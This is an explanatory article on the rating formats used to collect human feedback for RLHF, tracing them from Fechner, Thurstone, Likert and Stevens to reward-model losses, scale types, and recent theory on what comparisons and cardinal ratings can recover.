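# Rating scale formats for human feedback used to train AI systems

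## Rating formats and the path from a rating to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for a good result, such as a helpful answer or a readable summary. It became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one of several stages in training language models. The people who judge the outputs, usually called raters or annotators, do so in a set form called the rating format, such as picking a category, giving a number, moving a slider or choosing the better of two answers. The format limits what raters can express, affects how consistently different raters express it, and determines what arithmetic developers can justify doing with the answers.

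### Six ways to judge the same four answers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Why is the sky blue? Explain it to a ten-year-old in three sentences," and the chatbot produces four candidate answers. Answer A explains correctly, in plain words, that air scatters blue light more than red. B gives the same explanation but uses the word "wavelength" without explaining it. C is correct but a full page long. D is short and friendly but wrongly says the sky is blue because it reflects the sea. The table gives invented entries for one rater.

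| Format | What the rater does | What the rater enters |
|---|---|---|
| Category scaling | Puts each answer into one of seven ordered categories, from 1 (very poor) to 7 (excellent) | A 6, B 5, C 5, D 2 |
| Magnitude estimation | Gives each answer a number in proportion to its quality, with B as the reference at 20 | A 40, C 15, D 5 |
| Slider (visual analogue scale) | Marks a point on a line from "very poor" to "excellent", which the software stores as 0 to 100 | A 88, B 70, C 63, D 15 |
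| Pairwise comparison | Chooses the better of two answers | A over B, and so on for up to six pairs |
| Graded comparison | Chooses the better of two answers and adds by how much | A slightly better than B; A much better than D |
| Best-worst scaling | Picks the best and the worst of the four | Best A, worst D |

Magnitude estimation is the least familiar of these. In Hanover College's instructions for a classroom version with tones, the experimenter plays a standard tone and assigns it a value, say 20. A listener who finds the next tone twice as intense should answer 40, and one who finds it much less intense might answer 5. The scale has no top, so a rater can always give a higher number to something far better than anything before it. Linguists have applied the method to sentences. The University of Edinburgh's *WebExp Demo Paradigm* describes a version in which people give a reference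 sentence any number they like and then rate the acceptability of other sentences in proportion to it.

Category scaling limits how high a rating can go and how small a difference raters can record. The rater above may well think B is a little better than C, but on a seven-point scale both get a 5. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's reply are the same format with two categories. A slider lets raters record much smaller differences, but it still has a maximum rating.

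Comparisons come in more variants than the table shows. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, gives a five-step graded comparison, from "A much better" through "tie" to "B much better". It also gives an eight-step one from early work at the AI company Anthropic, which has no midpoint for a tie because the number of steps is even. Best-worst scaling gets several comparisons from one judgement. A rater who picks A as the best of four items and D as the worst settles five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the order of B and C unknown.

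The term "Likert scale" causes some confusion because people often use it for any category scale from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7, while Lambert uses it for graded comparisons. Both formats store a single integer, but the first records a rating of one response and the second records how strongly the rater prefers one response over another.

Rating one item on its own and comparing items have opposite weaknesses. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a rating of a single item has no anchor, so the rater must work to stay consistent across items. In a comparison, the other item serves as the anchor. They consider comparisons generally easier to give and less prone to bias, although each one provides little information. A comparison also doesn't show whether the preferred answer is good in absolute terms, because one answer is chosen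 even when both are wrong.

### Where the formats come from

Psychologists developed these formats, or earlier versions of them, long before they were used to train AI systems. Gustav Fechner, a German physicist and philosopher, founded the measurement of sensation in 1860. He measured the distance between two sensations by counting the smallest noticeable steps, in weight or brightness for example, between the stimuli that caused them. His method required stimuli that could be measured physically.

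Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, removed that need in 1927. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* starts from the observation that a judge who compares the same two handwriting specimens several times will not always prefer the same one. Thurstone inferred that each specimen produces an impression that varies around a most common value. The further apart the two specimens' most common values are, relative to this variation, the more often the judge picks the same specimen. An experimenter can therefore use the proportion of choices to calculate the distance between the specimens on a scale of perceived excellence. Thurstone later wrote in *The Measurement of Value* that the law's main characteristic was perhaps its independence from any physical measurement.

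In 1932, Rensis Likert proposed a labour-saving way to measure attitudes. His subjects responded to each of a series of statements by marking one of five options, from "strongly approve" to "strongly disapprove", and he scored the responses 1 to 5 and added them up. *A Study of the Likert Technique of Attitude Scale Construction* reports that these totals correlated at 0.99 with totals from a more elaborate statistical scoring. Uneven spacing between the categories can average out in a sum over many statements, but not when a rater gives one number to one chatbot answer.

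S. S. Stevens of Harvard introduced magnitude estimation in the 1950s, some two decades after Likert's scale, and used it to argue that sensation grows as a power of physical intensity. He had already spent years in a dispute over whether sensation can be measured at all. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated the question for seven years and ended as divided as it began. Stevens replied with a four-page article in *Science* that introduced the terms for scale types used in most later discussion.

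### From the rater's entry to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) outlines RLHF in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model until it can follow a user's request. They then collect people's judgements of its answers and use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single score. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Developers use a reward model because the language model generates far more answers in training than any workforce could read, and training would have to wait for each human judgement.

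A reward model is usually a language model whose final layer, which predicts the next word, has been replaced with one that outputs a single score. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the simplest case in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. The network condenses the prompt and the answer into a long list of numbers (4,096 in the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA model), and the score is a weighted sum of that list. Training adjusts the weights, and normally the rest of the network too, until the scores fit what the raters entered.

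What counts as a fit depends on the route. With ratings, the obvious choice is regression. If s is the rating that answer y to prompt x received, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score, training minimises the average over all rated answers of

(r(x, y) − s)²

When several people rate an answer, the best score under this squared error is the mean of their ratings, so if three raters give A a 5, a 6 and a 7, the target is 6. If the ratings are category labels, someone must first choose a number for each label. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a system in which users mark an agent's action as good, bad, successful or failed, and the researchers map those words to values before they fit the reward model.

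With comparisons there is no number to fit, only a record of who won. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, a close relative of Thurstone's law. It makes the probability that a rater prefers A to B depend on nothing except the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability climbs towards 1 as A's lead grows. To train the reward model, developers maximise the probability of the choices that the raters actually made. For each comparison this amounts to minimising

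−log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

which is the Bradley-Terry loss.

If 75 of 100 raters prefer A to B, solving the formula for the score difference gives ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10. Training moves the difference toward the same value. The average loss over the 100 judgements is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.56 at a difference of 1.10, and 0.63 at a difference of 2. It rises past 1.10 because the loss on the 25 dissenting judgements increases by more than the loss on the other 75 decreases. A preference rate of 90% corresponds to a difference of about 2.20. If all 100 raters choose A, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so something other than the data has to limit the difference.

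The 1.10 measures how much better people think A is only under certain assumptions. Nobody in the example said how much better A was, and the figure comes entirely from how often they disagreed. *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, a paper built on Thurstone's law, describes a case where one gap in perceived excellence is one and a half times as large as another, yet judges notice each gap 71% of the time, because impressions of some specimens fluctuate more than those of others. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't account for such differences in fluctuation.

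Thurstone originally meant his law for one person who judges the same pair many times. He thought it could safely be extended to a group in which each member judges once, as long as the group "is not split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features. RLHF pools raters this way. A 75% preference for A gives a score difference of 1.10 whether all the raters find A slightly better but waver, or three quarters of them always want the plain answer and one quarter always want the technical term.

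As Liu and colleagues stress, comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves the loss unchanged. Developers can also convert ratings into comparisons. Lambert describes how the builders of UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, paired the highest-rated answer to each prompt with a random lower-rated one. In the sky example, the category ratings of 6, 5, 5 and 2 yield five usable pairs and one tie, the same pairs that best-worst scaling gave with two clicks, but the conversion loses the information that D was a 2 and not a 4. Anthropic's eight-step comparisons also lost information, because its researchers reduced them to a plain win or loss before training the reward model. Some later losses do use the stated strength of preference.

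In the last step the reward model takes the raters' place. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards the kinds of answer that scored well. Liu and colleagues write the objective as the average score minus a penalty:

average of r(x, y) − τ × (divergence from the starting model)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the language model's probabilities have moved from those it had before this step, and τ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Developers add the penalty because the reward model is imperfect, and without it the language model will drift towards outputs that the reward model scores too highly. A quirk of the rating format that affects the scores, such as raters' reluctance to use the top category, can become one of the reward model's flaws.

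### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Both routes apply arithmetic to human judgements, and whether the results are meaningful depends on the kind of scale the judgements form. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) classified scales by how much their numbers can be changed without losing what they represent.

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers is meaningful. On a scale of mineral hardness, for example, a higher number means a harder mineral, and any relabelling that preserves the order works as well as the original. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, differences are meaningful too, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30. The zero is a convention, so one may add a constant or change the unit, and it makes no sense to call 20 degrees twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, which makes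 ratios meaningful as well. A plank that is twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in feet.

Category ratings are at least ordinal. Whether they are more than that is contested, but using squared error implicitly treats them as if they were. Suppose one answer is rated 4 and 4, and another 2 and 6, so both have a mean of 4. Relabeling the top two categories, so that 6 becomes 9 and 7 becomes 10, preserves the order of the categories but raises the second answer's mean to 5.5. On a merely ordinal scale, the new labels are as valid as the old ones, so the ratings do not determine which answer should get the higher reward.

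Magnitude estimates raise a similar problem. In the table, A is rated 40, B 20 and D 5. The difference between A and B (20 points) is larger than the difference between B and D (15 points), but the ratio is smaller, since A's rating is twice B's and B's is four times D's. A reward model trained with squared error on the raw numbers will therefore learn a larger gap between A and B, while one trained on their logarithms will learn a larger gap between B and D. If raters judge in ratios, the logarithm is the natural choice, and Stevens allowed it only for ratio scales.

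Stevens was less strict about averaging ordinal ratings than his reputation suggests. He wrote that most scales in psychology are ordinal and that means computed on them are in error to the extent that the steps are unequal, but he granted that the practice often leads to fruitful results and saw no good purpose in outlawing it. Statisticians have objected to the typology itself. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that its users ignore criticisms that date back to its introduction. For RLHF, the narrower practical issue is which kind of scale a reward needs, which is a theoretical question.

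### Reliability, agreement and validity

Suppose many raters have scored the four answers. To compute split-half reliability, a researcher randomly divides the judgements into two halves, calculates each answer's score in each half, and correlates the two sets of scores. If one half gives means of 6.2, 5.1, 4.8 and 2.0 and the other gives 5.9, 5.3, 4.6 and 2.4, the correlation is 0.99, and a new group of similar raters would very probably produce much the same scores. This correlation, r, measures the reliability of scores based on only half the data, so researchers often use the Spearman-Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), to estimate the reliability of the full set.

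Inter-rater agreement measures how often two people give the same verdict on a single answer. Raw percentages overstate the raters' consistency when one verdict is very common. If two raters each call 90% of answers "good", they will agree on 82% of them by chance. Chance-corrected measures such as Cohen's kappa subtract chance agreement from observed agreement, then divide by the largest value that difference could take. Observed agreement of 91% then gives a kappa of (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

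Agreement between raters and the reliability of their average can differ widely. If 75% of raters prefer A in a pair, two raters drawn at random agree only 62.5% of the time, which is low agreement. Yet repeated samples of a thousand raters will all put the preference rate within a few points of 75%, so the average is highly reliable. This combination is expected when people's tastes really differ and the researcher averages over many raters. Comparing rating formats by agreement can therefore give a different result from comparing them by split-half reliability. Coarser scales also have a built-in advantage on raw agreement because they give raters fewer ways to differ.

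Neither figure shows that the scores have validity, meaning that they measure what the developer wanted. Raters can agree almost perfectly on scores that lack it. Answer D, which describes the sky as a mirror of the sea, is short and charming but wrong. Raters who don't remember the physics might all give it a 7. They would then agree completely, and every split of the data would reproduce the score. The reward model would learn to favour confident, friendly errors, and the language model would learn to write them. Milder versions of this problem are well documented. Lambert lists length, formatting, flattery of the user's opinions and the opening words of an answer among the features that sway preferences. Several of these effects come from habits that raters share, so adding more raters of the same kind does not average them out. To detect the problem, a researcher needs evidence from outside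 the ratings, such as a fact-check, an expert's verdict or the outcome of a task.

### What can count as evidence for a format

Physical stimuli offer the cleanest outside standard for testing a rating format, because an experimenter who knows how bright a light is can see how the format affects people's reports of it. For instance, Mertens, Mertens and Lerche (2021), in *On the difficulty to think in ratios*, compared ordinary magnitude estimation with a version in which smaller numbers stood for brighter stimuli, to find out whether trouble with ratios affects the answers. Texts have no comparable physical measurement, so researchers have people judge the same texts in two or more formats and compare reliability, effort and the match with some independent criterion. Studies of chatbot annotation apply this method to the kind of answers used in RLHF, and can show whether the format alone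 changes which answer raters prefer.

Only training can establish whether the choice of format matters for the finished model. The most direct experiment collects judgements of the same answers in two formats, trains a model on each set and compares the results. This is expensive, and the loss usually changes along with the format, so it is hard to tell which of them caused a difference. Measurement theory helps by showing in advance what a given loss can recover from a given kind of judgement.

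Developers record what they do but seldom explain why. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model had come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The largest recent human preference datasets that model developers have made public are those in NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. Lambert adds that the effect of small changes to the rater's interface is not well studied.

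## Theory: what kind of scale a reward needs

Training raises an average of many rewards. Stevens's scale types lead to a test of whether using numbers this way is sound. The result must still hold after any change of numbers that the scale allows. An ordinal scale allows any change that keeps the order, an interval scale allows a new zero and unit, and a ratio scale allows only a new unit.

### Averaging category ratings

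Suppose a rater scores two models on the same two prompts, using five categories. Model 1 gets the top category on one prompt and the bottom category on the other, while model 2 gets the middle category on both. With the usual values of 1 to 5, both models average 3. The table adds two other sets of values that keep the categories in order.

| Values of the five categories | Mean of model 1 (top, bottom) | Mean of model 2 (middle, middle) | Better model |
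|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 6 | 3 | 2 | Model 1 |
| 0, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3 | 4 | Model 2 |

Giving five rating categories the values 0, 1, 2, 3, 6 suits a rater who thinks the top category is much better than the rest, while 0, 3, 4, 5, 6 suits one who thinks the bottom category is much worse than the rest. If the ratings are only ordinal, we can't tell from them which kind of rater gave them, so we can't use them to determine which model is better. Fixing the ends of the scale doesn't help, since both sets run from 0 to 6.

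Some comparisons of averages don't depend on the spacing between rating levels. If model 1 had ratings of 5 and 3 and model 2 had 4 and 2, model 1 would have the higher average under any values that keep the levels in order, because its better answer is rated above model 2's better answer and its worse answer above model 2's worse one. Spacing matters when one model has the higher top rating and the other has the higher bottom rating. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a test that suits training, in which data are sufficient for a purpose if every reward function that fits them leads to the same result. The ratings in the table fail this test because three sets of values fit them and lead to three different results.

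In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) applied this kind of objection to the standard way of ranking text generators, which was to compare the average ratings of their outputs. In economic terms, such an average estimates expected utility, where utility is a number for how good a person finds an outcome. The estimate makes sense only if differences between the numbers are meaningful. They cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers with Likert scales treated the steps as equal, and only one of them gave a reason. Standardising each rater's scores doesn't make unequal steps equal, because subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation changes only the zero and the unit.

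Even a scale with equal steps can rank models wrongly, because raters have to round. Suppose a rater's utilities run from 0 to 5 and the rater rounds each one up to a whole number. Model X writes two texts worth 2.9 each, and model Y writes texts worth 2.1 and 3.1. X is better on average, by 2.9 to 2.6, but its ratings are 3 and 3 while Y's are 3 and 4, so Y has the higher average rating, 3.5 to 3. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that the order reverses whenever rounding favours the worse model by more than the true difference. Rounding can shift the comparison by no more than one category, so it matters most when two models are close, as a new model and its predecessor often are. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend continuous scales instead. A slider nearly eliminates the rounding, though raters can still use the line unevenly.

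Averaging scores across raters is also difficult because raters use the scale differently. If one rater spreads answers over the whole of a 100-point slider and another keeps between 45 and 55, the first has ten times the influence on the average. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky draw on an earlier proof that utilities can be averaged across people who agree on the best and worst outcomes and give those two the same values. In machine translation, a correct and an incorrect reference translation can serve as these endpoints, but there is no single best story or chatbot reply to use as the upper endpoint. Magnitude estimation gives raters only one shared reference item, which is not provably enough.

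Their experiment is less decisive than their argument. Ninety crowdworkers read stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Earlier work suggested five results, such as a preference for each GPT-3 model over the next smaller one. Average ratings on a five-point scale recovered two of the five. When the workers instead estimated the percentage chance that one system was the better writer, their answers recovered all five. But the average ratings did put the four GPT-3 models in the expected order, and two of the gaps were just too small to be statistically significant. The percentage estimates were also judgments of whole systems instead of single stories, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of averaging.

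### What each training method needs

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves the same answer on top, so ordinal scores are enough. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue more generally that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, so a plain classifier trained to predict whether an answer won its comparison can replace the Bradley-Terry model. Their argument holds for methods that pick the best of several samples, but not for training that must weigh gains on one prompt against losses on another or that penalizes moving away from the starting model.

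Maximising mean reward involves such trades, and ordinal scores fail the test for the same reason as in the table. Interval scores pass because changing their unit and zero leaves the models' means in the same order. The zero can differ between prompts, since all the models answer the same prompts and any shift adds the same amount to each model's mean. The unit must be the same for every prompt, because doubling every score on one prompt would double that prompt's weight. Mean reward therefore needs scores whose differences are comparable across prompts.

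The Kullback-Leibler penalty makes the spacing matter even on a single prompt. The model that achieves the best balance between reward and penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

(its probability under the starting model) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

where β is the weight of the penalty, the τ of the earlier formula. Adding a constant to all the rewards on a prompt multiplies every term by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to 1. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β, so a developer who tunes β can undo it. A non-linear change alters the probabilities in a way that no choice of β can undo in general.

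Suppose the starting model produces three answers equally often, and a rater gives them magnitude estimates of 10, 20 and 40. One developer divides the estimates by 10 and uses 1, 2 and 4 as rewards. Another uses the natural logarithms of the estimates. Both set β to 1. The table shows the probability of each answer after training, for this rater and for another who rates the same answers 20, 40 and 80.

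| Reward | Weakest answer | Middle answer | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate divided by 10 | 4.2% | 11.4% | 84.4% |
| Logarithm of estimate | 14.3% | 28.6% | 57.1% |
| Estimate divided by 10, all estimates doubled | 0.2% | 1.8% | 98.0% |
| Logarithm of estimate, all estimates doubled | 14.3% | 28.6% | 57.1% |

No value of β makes the first two rows match, because the upper gap is always twice the lower one on the raw numbers and equal to it on the logarithms. The lower half of the table shows the effect of changing the unit, which is arbitrary on a ratio scale. If a rater doubles every number, the logarithms only shift by a constant and the trained model stays the same, but with raw estimates training becomes far more aggressive. A single β can't correct for this if each rater picks a different unit. This is another reason to use logarithms if raters judge in ratios.

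Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same issue. *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (2024) rearranges the formula so that the reward equals β times the logarithm of the factor by which an answer's probability has grown, plus a constant that depends on the prompt. A model trained this way therefore has an implied reward, and the gaps between the rewards of different answers determine the model's probabilities.

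Developers can also discard the spacing between rewards on purpose. *InfAlign* (2024) replaces each reward with a calibrated value between 0 and 1, based on where the answer ranks among the starting model's outputs. Changing the original rewards without changing their order doesn't affect this value, so training on it passes the test for ordinal scores. It passes because the method imposes its own spacing, in which a rise from the 50th to the 60th percentile counts as much as one from the 90th to the 100th, regardless of how raters judge the difference.

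### How Bradley-Terry derives intervals from choices

A single comparison is ordinal, but the Bradley-Terry model converts the share of raters who prefer one answer into a difference between scores. If 75% prefer A to B, A scores ln 3 higher than B. The model also requires these differences to add up, so if 75% prefer B to C, A should score ln 9 higher than C, and 90% should prefer A to C. Researchers can test such predictions with enough repeated comparisons, so there is more reason to treat these scores as an interval scale than there is for a set of category labels.

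The size of the gaps still depends on assumptions. Sun and colleagues assume that every answer to a prompt has one fixed utility, and that each rater perceives it with some personal bias and picks whichever answer seems better. They also assume that the difference between a rater's biases for two answers follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than a normal distribution, and that this distribution is the same for all prompts and pairs. Using a normal distribution instead gives a version of Thurstone's model.

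The choice between these curves changes the relative sizes of the intervals. A 75% preference corresponds to a gap of 1.10 under the logistic curve and 0.67 under the normal one, while a 99.9% preference corresponds to 6.91 and 3.09. The larger gap is 6.3 times the smaller one on the logistic scale and 4.6 times on the normal scale, so no change of unit turns one scale into the other. Data from ordinary pairs will rarely show which curve fits better. In the example with A, B and C, the normal curve predicts that 91% will prefer A to C, and the logistic curve predicts 90%.

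Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise carry more information about the reward than comparisons without noise, because error-free choices reveal only the order. This depends on the precise form of the noise and doesn't hold for many other kinds. It also requires knowing how often people make each choice, which developers seldom observe. According to Sun and colleagues, a typical dataset compares each answer with another only once. By contrast, Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between models, had collected over 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models.

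A reward model makes up for the lack of repeated comparisons by pooling data from similar answers. In the linear case that Liu and colleagues describe, fitting the model is a logistic regression on the difference between two answers' features. The model can learn from a thousand different pairs that people choose answers with a certain feature three quarters of the time. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network's estimates approach the true reward, up to a constant, as comparisons accumulate. The proof assumes that the true reward varies smoothly with the features and that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model.

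Because raters compare answers to the same prompt, a different constant can be added to the rewards for each prompt without affecting any predicted choice. These constants do not change which policy maximises mean reward or the penalised objective, but they can if the rewards are first transformed non-linearly, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They still want such a transformation because they doubt that Bradley-Terry scores measure utility. Suppose one answer beats a good reference answer 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. A reader would hardly notice the difference, but with β at 1, training on the raw scores multiplies the odds of the second answer over the first by about 10.

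Their remedy is to score each answer by the logarithm of its probability of beating the reference. The factor of 10 then falls to 1.01. Subtracting the reference answer's score also cancels the unknown constant, which both scores on a prompt contain. In experiments with a small Google model, the transformed reward led to larger improvements for the same distance from the starting model. However, the transformation relies on the developer's judgement, which the comparisons don't supply, that an answer is good if it beats the reference and that further improvement is worth little.

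### What comparisons cannot determine

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that a better algorithm can't close this gap in the data. If an algorithm knows only which answer is better in each same-prompt comparison, it can't always pick the model a developer would prefer from a set of feasible models, no matter how many comparisons it receives.

The proof needs two models and two prompts. Suppose one prompt asks about a drug dose and the other asks for a thank-you letter. Model 1 gives the right dose but misspells a word in the letter. Model 2 spells everything correctly but gives a dangerous dose. Their answers to all other prompts are identical. Now imagine two developers:

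- For the first, the right dose is worth 100 units more than the wrong one, and the clean letter is worth 1 unit more than the misspelt one. This developer prefers model 1.
- For the second, who sells a proofreading tool, the values are 1 and 100. This developer prefers model 2.

Both developers prefer the right dose to the wrong one and the clean letter to the misspelt one, and they can agree on every other comparison of answers. Their datasets are then identical, so an algorithm choosing between the same two models must return the same model to both developers, and that model is wrong for one of them. More comparisons of the same kind don't help, because the developers would answer those alike as well. Choosing at random doesn't help either, because it can't always give both developers the right model.

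The proof assumes that no third model can both give the right dose and spell the letter correctly. If one could, the order of the answers would be enough to select it. The theorem's practical importance therefore depends on how often training has to worsen the answer to one prompt to improve the answer to another. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out comparisons during a DPO run and found that 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with, although the average loss fell. That suggests such trade-offs occur, though a higher loss on a comparison doesn't prove that the model's answer got worse.

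The theorem assumes data that record only which answer is better, not how often raters choose it, so it doesn't cover Bradley-Terry scores. Whitfill and Slocum have a separate objection to those scores. An answer with a spelling slip and one with a dangerous medical error can each lose nearly every comparison with a corrected version. If both lose 99% of the time, the Bradley-Terry gap is 4.60 in each case, and mean reward treats the two corrections as equally valuable. The frequency measures how reliably people notice a difference and agree on it, not how much it matters. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) had already asked, in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, how training weighs instructions about healthcare against choices of food.

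An impossibility theorem of this kind shows that a method must sometimes fail, but not how badly. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) supplies a bound for a related problem, in which the trade-offs are between users with different tastes. It covers Nash learning from human feedback, a method that looks for a model whose answers hold their own in comparisons against any rival's. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and each user's choices follow a Bradley-Terry curve of steepness k. The average utility is then at least

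(2/k) × (1 − e^−k)/(1 + e^−k)

of the best that any model no further from the starting model could achieve, apart from errors due to limited data. At k = 1, where a user picks the best possible answer over the worst 73% of the time, the guarantee is 92%. At k = 5, where the user does so 99% of the time, it drops to 39%. Comparisons can thus secure a good share of the attainable utility when choices are noisy, and the guarantee weakens as people become more consistent.

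### What reports of strength assume

Whitfill and Slocum instead propose collecting cardinal feedback, by asking raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. The reward model then learns score differences that match these amounts. They prove that, given enough data, maximising mean reward always selects the preferred model. The guarantee requires a gain of five units to be worth exactly five gains of one unit, whatever prompts they occur on, and category ratings don't meet this requirement.

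The proof assumes that raters can report strength on such a scale. It also assumes that utility rises linearly with money, so that the fifth dollar adds as much as the first, and that the stated amounts are the true ones, although nobody actually pays. Whether people can judge proportions is an empirical question that psychologists have studied with lights and sounds.

Putting several raters on one scale requires another assumption. Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation. They justify this with a theorem that rewards keep their meaning when all of them are multiplied by the same factor, but the theorem doesn't cover using a different factor for each rater. Suppose one rater values two medical answers at $50 and $100, and another values two points of style at $0.50 and $1. Both sets of values are identical after the division, so the difference in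 stakes is lost. The adjustment is harmless if raters see similar mixtures of prompts and care about them equally on average, which is close to the shared endpoints that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky require.

Raters can show how strongly they prefer an answer without giving a number. In the sky example, a rater might choose between a model that always gives answer B and one that gives A with probability q and D otherwise. If the rater is indifferent when q is 0.9, B lies nine tenths of the way from D to A. Skalse and colleagues note that choices between such lotteries determine utility except for its zero point and unit, if people maximise expected utility. The two developers in the proof would also give different answers if asked to compare the models directly. The theorem applies to comparisons between answers to one prompt, the kind developers usually collect. Whitfill and Slocum mention lottery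 choices as a possible source of cardinal ratings in future work.

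## Laboratory experiments on physical stimuli

Whitfill and Slocum's cardinal feedback depends on people's ability to judge proportions, which psychologists have tested mostly on sounds and lights. Researchers can use a sound level meter to confirm that people heard the same tones when using two rating formats, but the meter measures sound pressure, not loudness, so it can't show which format describes their experience correctly. Much of the dispute in this field comes from this limitation.

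### Magnitude estimation and the power law

In the standard condition of Mertens and colleagues' first study, the participant sits about 60 centimetres from a laptop in a dim room. On each trial the screen shows two grey rectangles, one above the other. One is the reference, which always has the same luminance (the physical measure of the light it gives off) and counts as 10. The other is one of eight test lights, four darker than the reference and four brighter, ranging from a tenth of its luminance to ten times it. The participant enters a number for the test light in proportion to the reference. Other versions of the method have no reference, and people choose their own number for the first stimulus.

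The experimenter then averages the answers across people, usually with the geometric mean, which is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the answers and converting the result back. Suppose one listener rates tones X and Y at 10 and 20, and another rates them at 100 and 50. The first finds Y twice as loud and the second finds X twice as loud, so the two should cancel out. The ordinary means are 55 for X and 35 for Y, which makes X look louder only because the second listener uses bigger numbers. The geometric mean is about 32 for both tones.

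Stevens found that averages of this kind follow a power law:

perceived intensity = k × (physical intensity)^a

The constant k depends on the units, and the exponent a depends on the type of stimulus. On logarithmic axes the law is a straight line with slope a. Stevens summarized the law as "equal stimulus ratios produce equal sensation ratios." The table gives three exponents from this research and what they imply.

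| Sensation | Exponent | Effect of doubling the stimulus | Stimulus needed to double the sensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a patch of light in the dark | 0.33 | 1.3 times as bright | 8.2 times the luminance |
| Loudness of a 3,000 Hz tone | 0.67 | 1.6 times as loud | 2.8 times the sound pressure |
| Electric shock through the fingers | 3.5 | 11 times as strong | 1.2 times the current |

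Fechner proposed a logarithmic law, in which each doubling of the stimulus adds the same amount to the sensation. A logarithmic curve always flattens, so it can't describe the numbers people give for electric shocks, which rise faster than the current.

A good fit to the power law doesn't prove that people report ratios correctly. If everyone reported the square root of what they sensed, the data would still follow a power law, with half the exponent. Group averages can also hide differences between people. Mertens and colleagues cite studies in which the law fitted group data but not individual participants' data, although other studies found a good fit for both.

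### Why category ratings and magnitude estimates disagree

Stevens and Eugene Galanter compared category ratings with magnitude estimates in *Ratio scales and category scales for a dozen perceptual continua* (1957). The curve of category ratings against magnitude estimates rose steeply at first and then flattened. The psychologist Warren Torgerson later observed that the curve is often close to logarithmic. In a hypothetical example, five lights with magnitude estimates of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 might get category ratings of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The steps from 5 to 10 and from 40 to 80 are then both one category, although the second is eight times as large in magnitude estimates.

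In *On the psychophysical law*, Stevens (1957) found the curve on dimensions of amount, such as loudness and brightness. He put pitch and position in a different class because stimuli on these dimensions differ in kind or place rather than amount. He attributed the curve to bias in category scales. People notice the same difference more easily between faint stimuli than between strong ones, so they use narrower categories at the faint end. In his view, magnitude estimates measure the sensation itself, while category ratings partly measure how well people can tell stimuli apart.

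Torgerson suggested in 1961 that people perceive only one relation between two stimuli and report it in whatever form the experimenter requests. A listener who hears one tone as somewhat louder than another may say "one category higher" in one task and "twice as loud" in another. Experimenters who treat the answers as differences will derive one scale, and those who treat them as ratios will derive another that is exponentially related to it. Torgerson thought choosing between the two scales would be a "decision, not a discovery".

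His idea can be tested without assuming that the numbers are accurate, because ratios and differences can put pairs in different orders. The ratio of 2 to 1 is larger than the ratio of 7 to 5, but the difference is smaller. People who can judge both ratios and differences should therefore rank some pairs differently in the two tasks. In 1984 Mellers, Davis and Birnbaum summarised experiments in which people ranked the pairs the same way in both tasks, for loudness, pitch, heaviness, the darkness of greys and the likeableness of adjectives.

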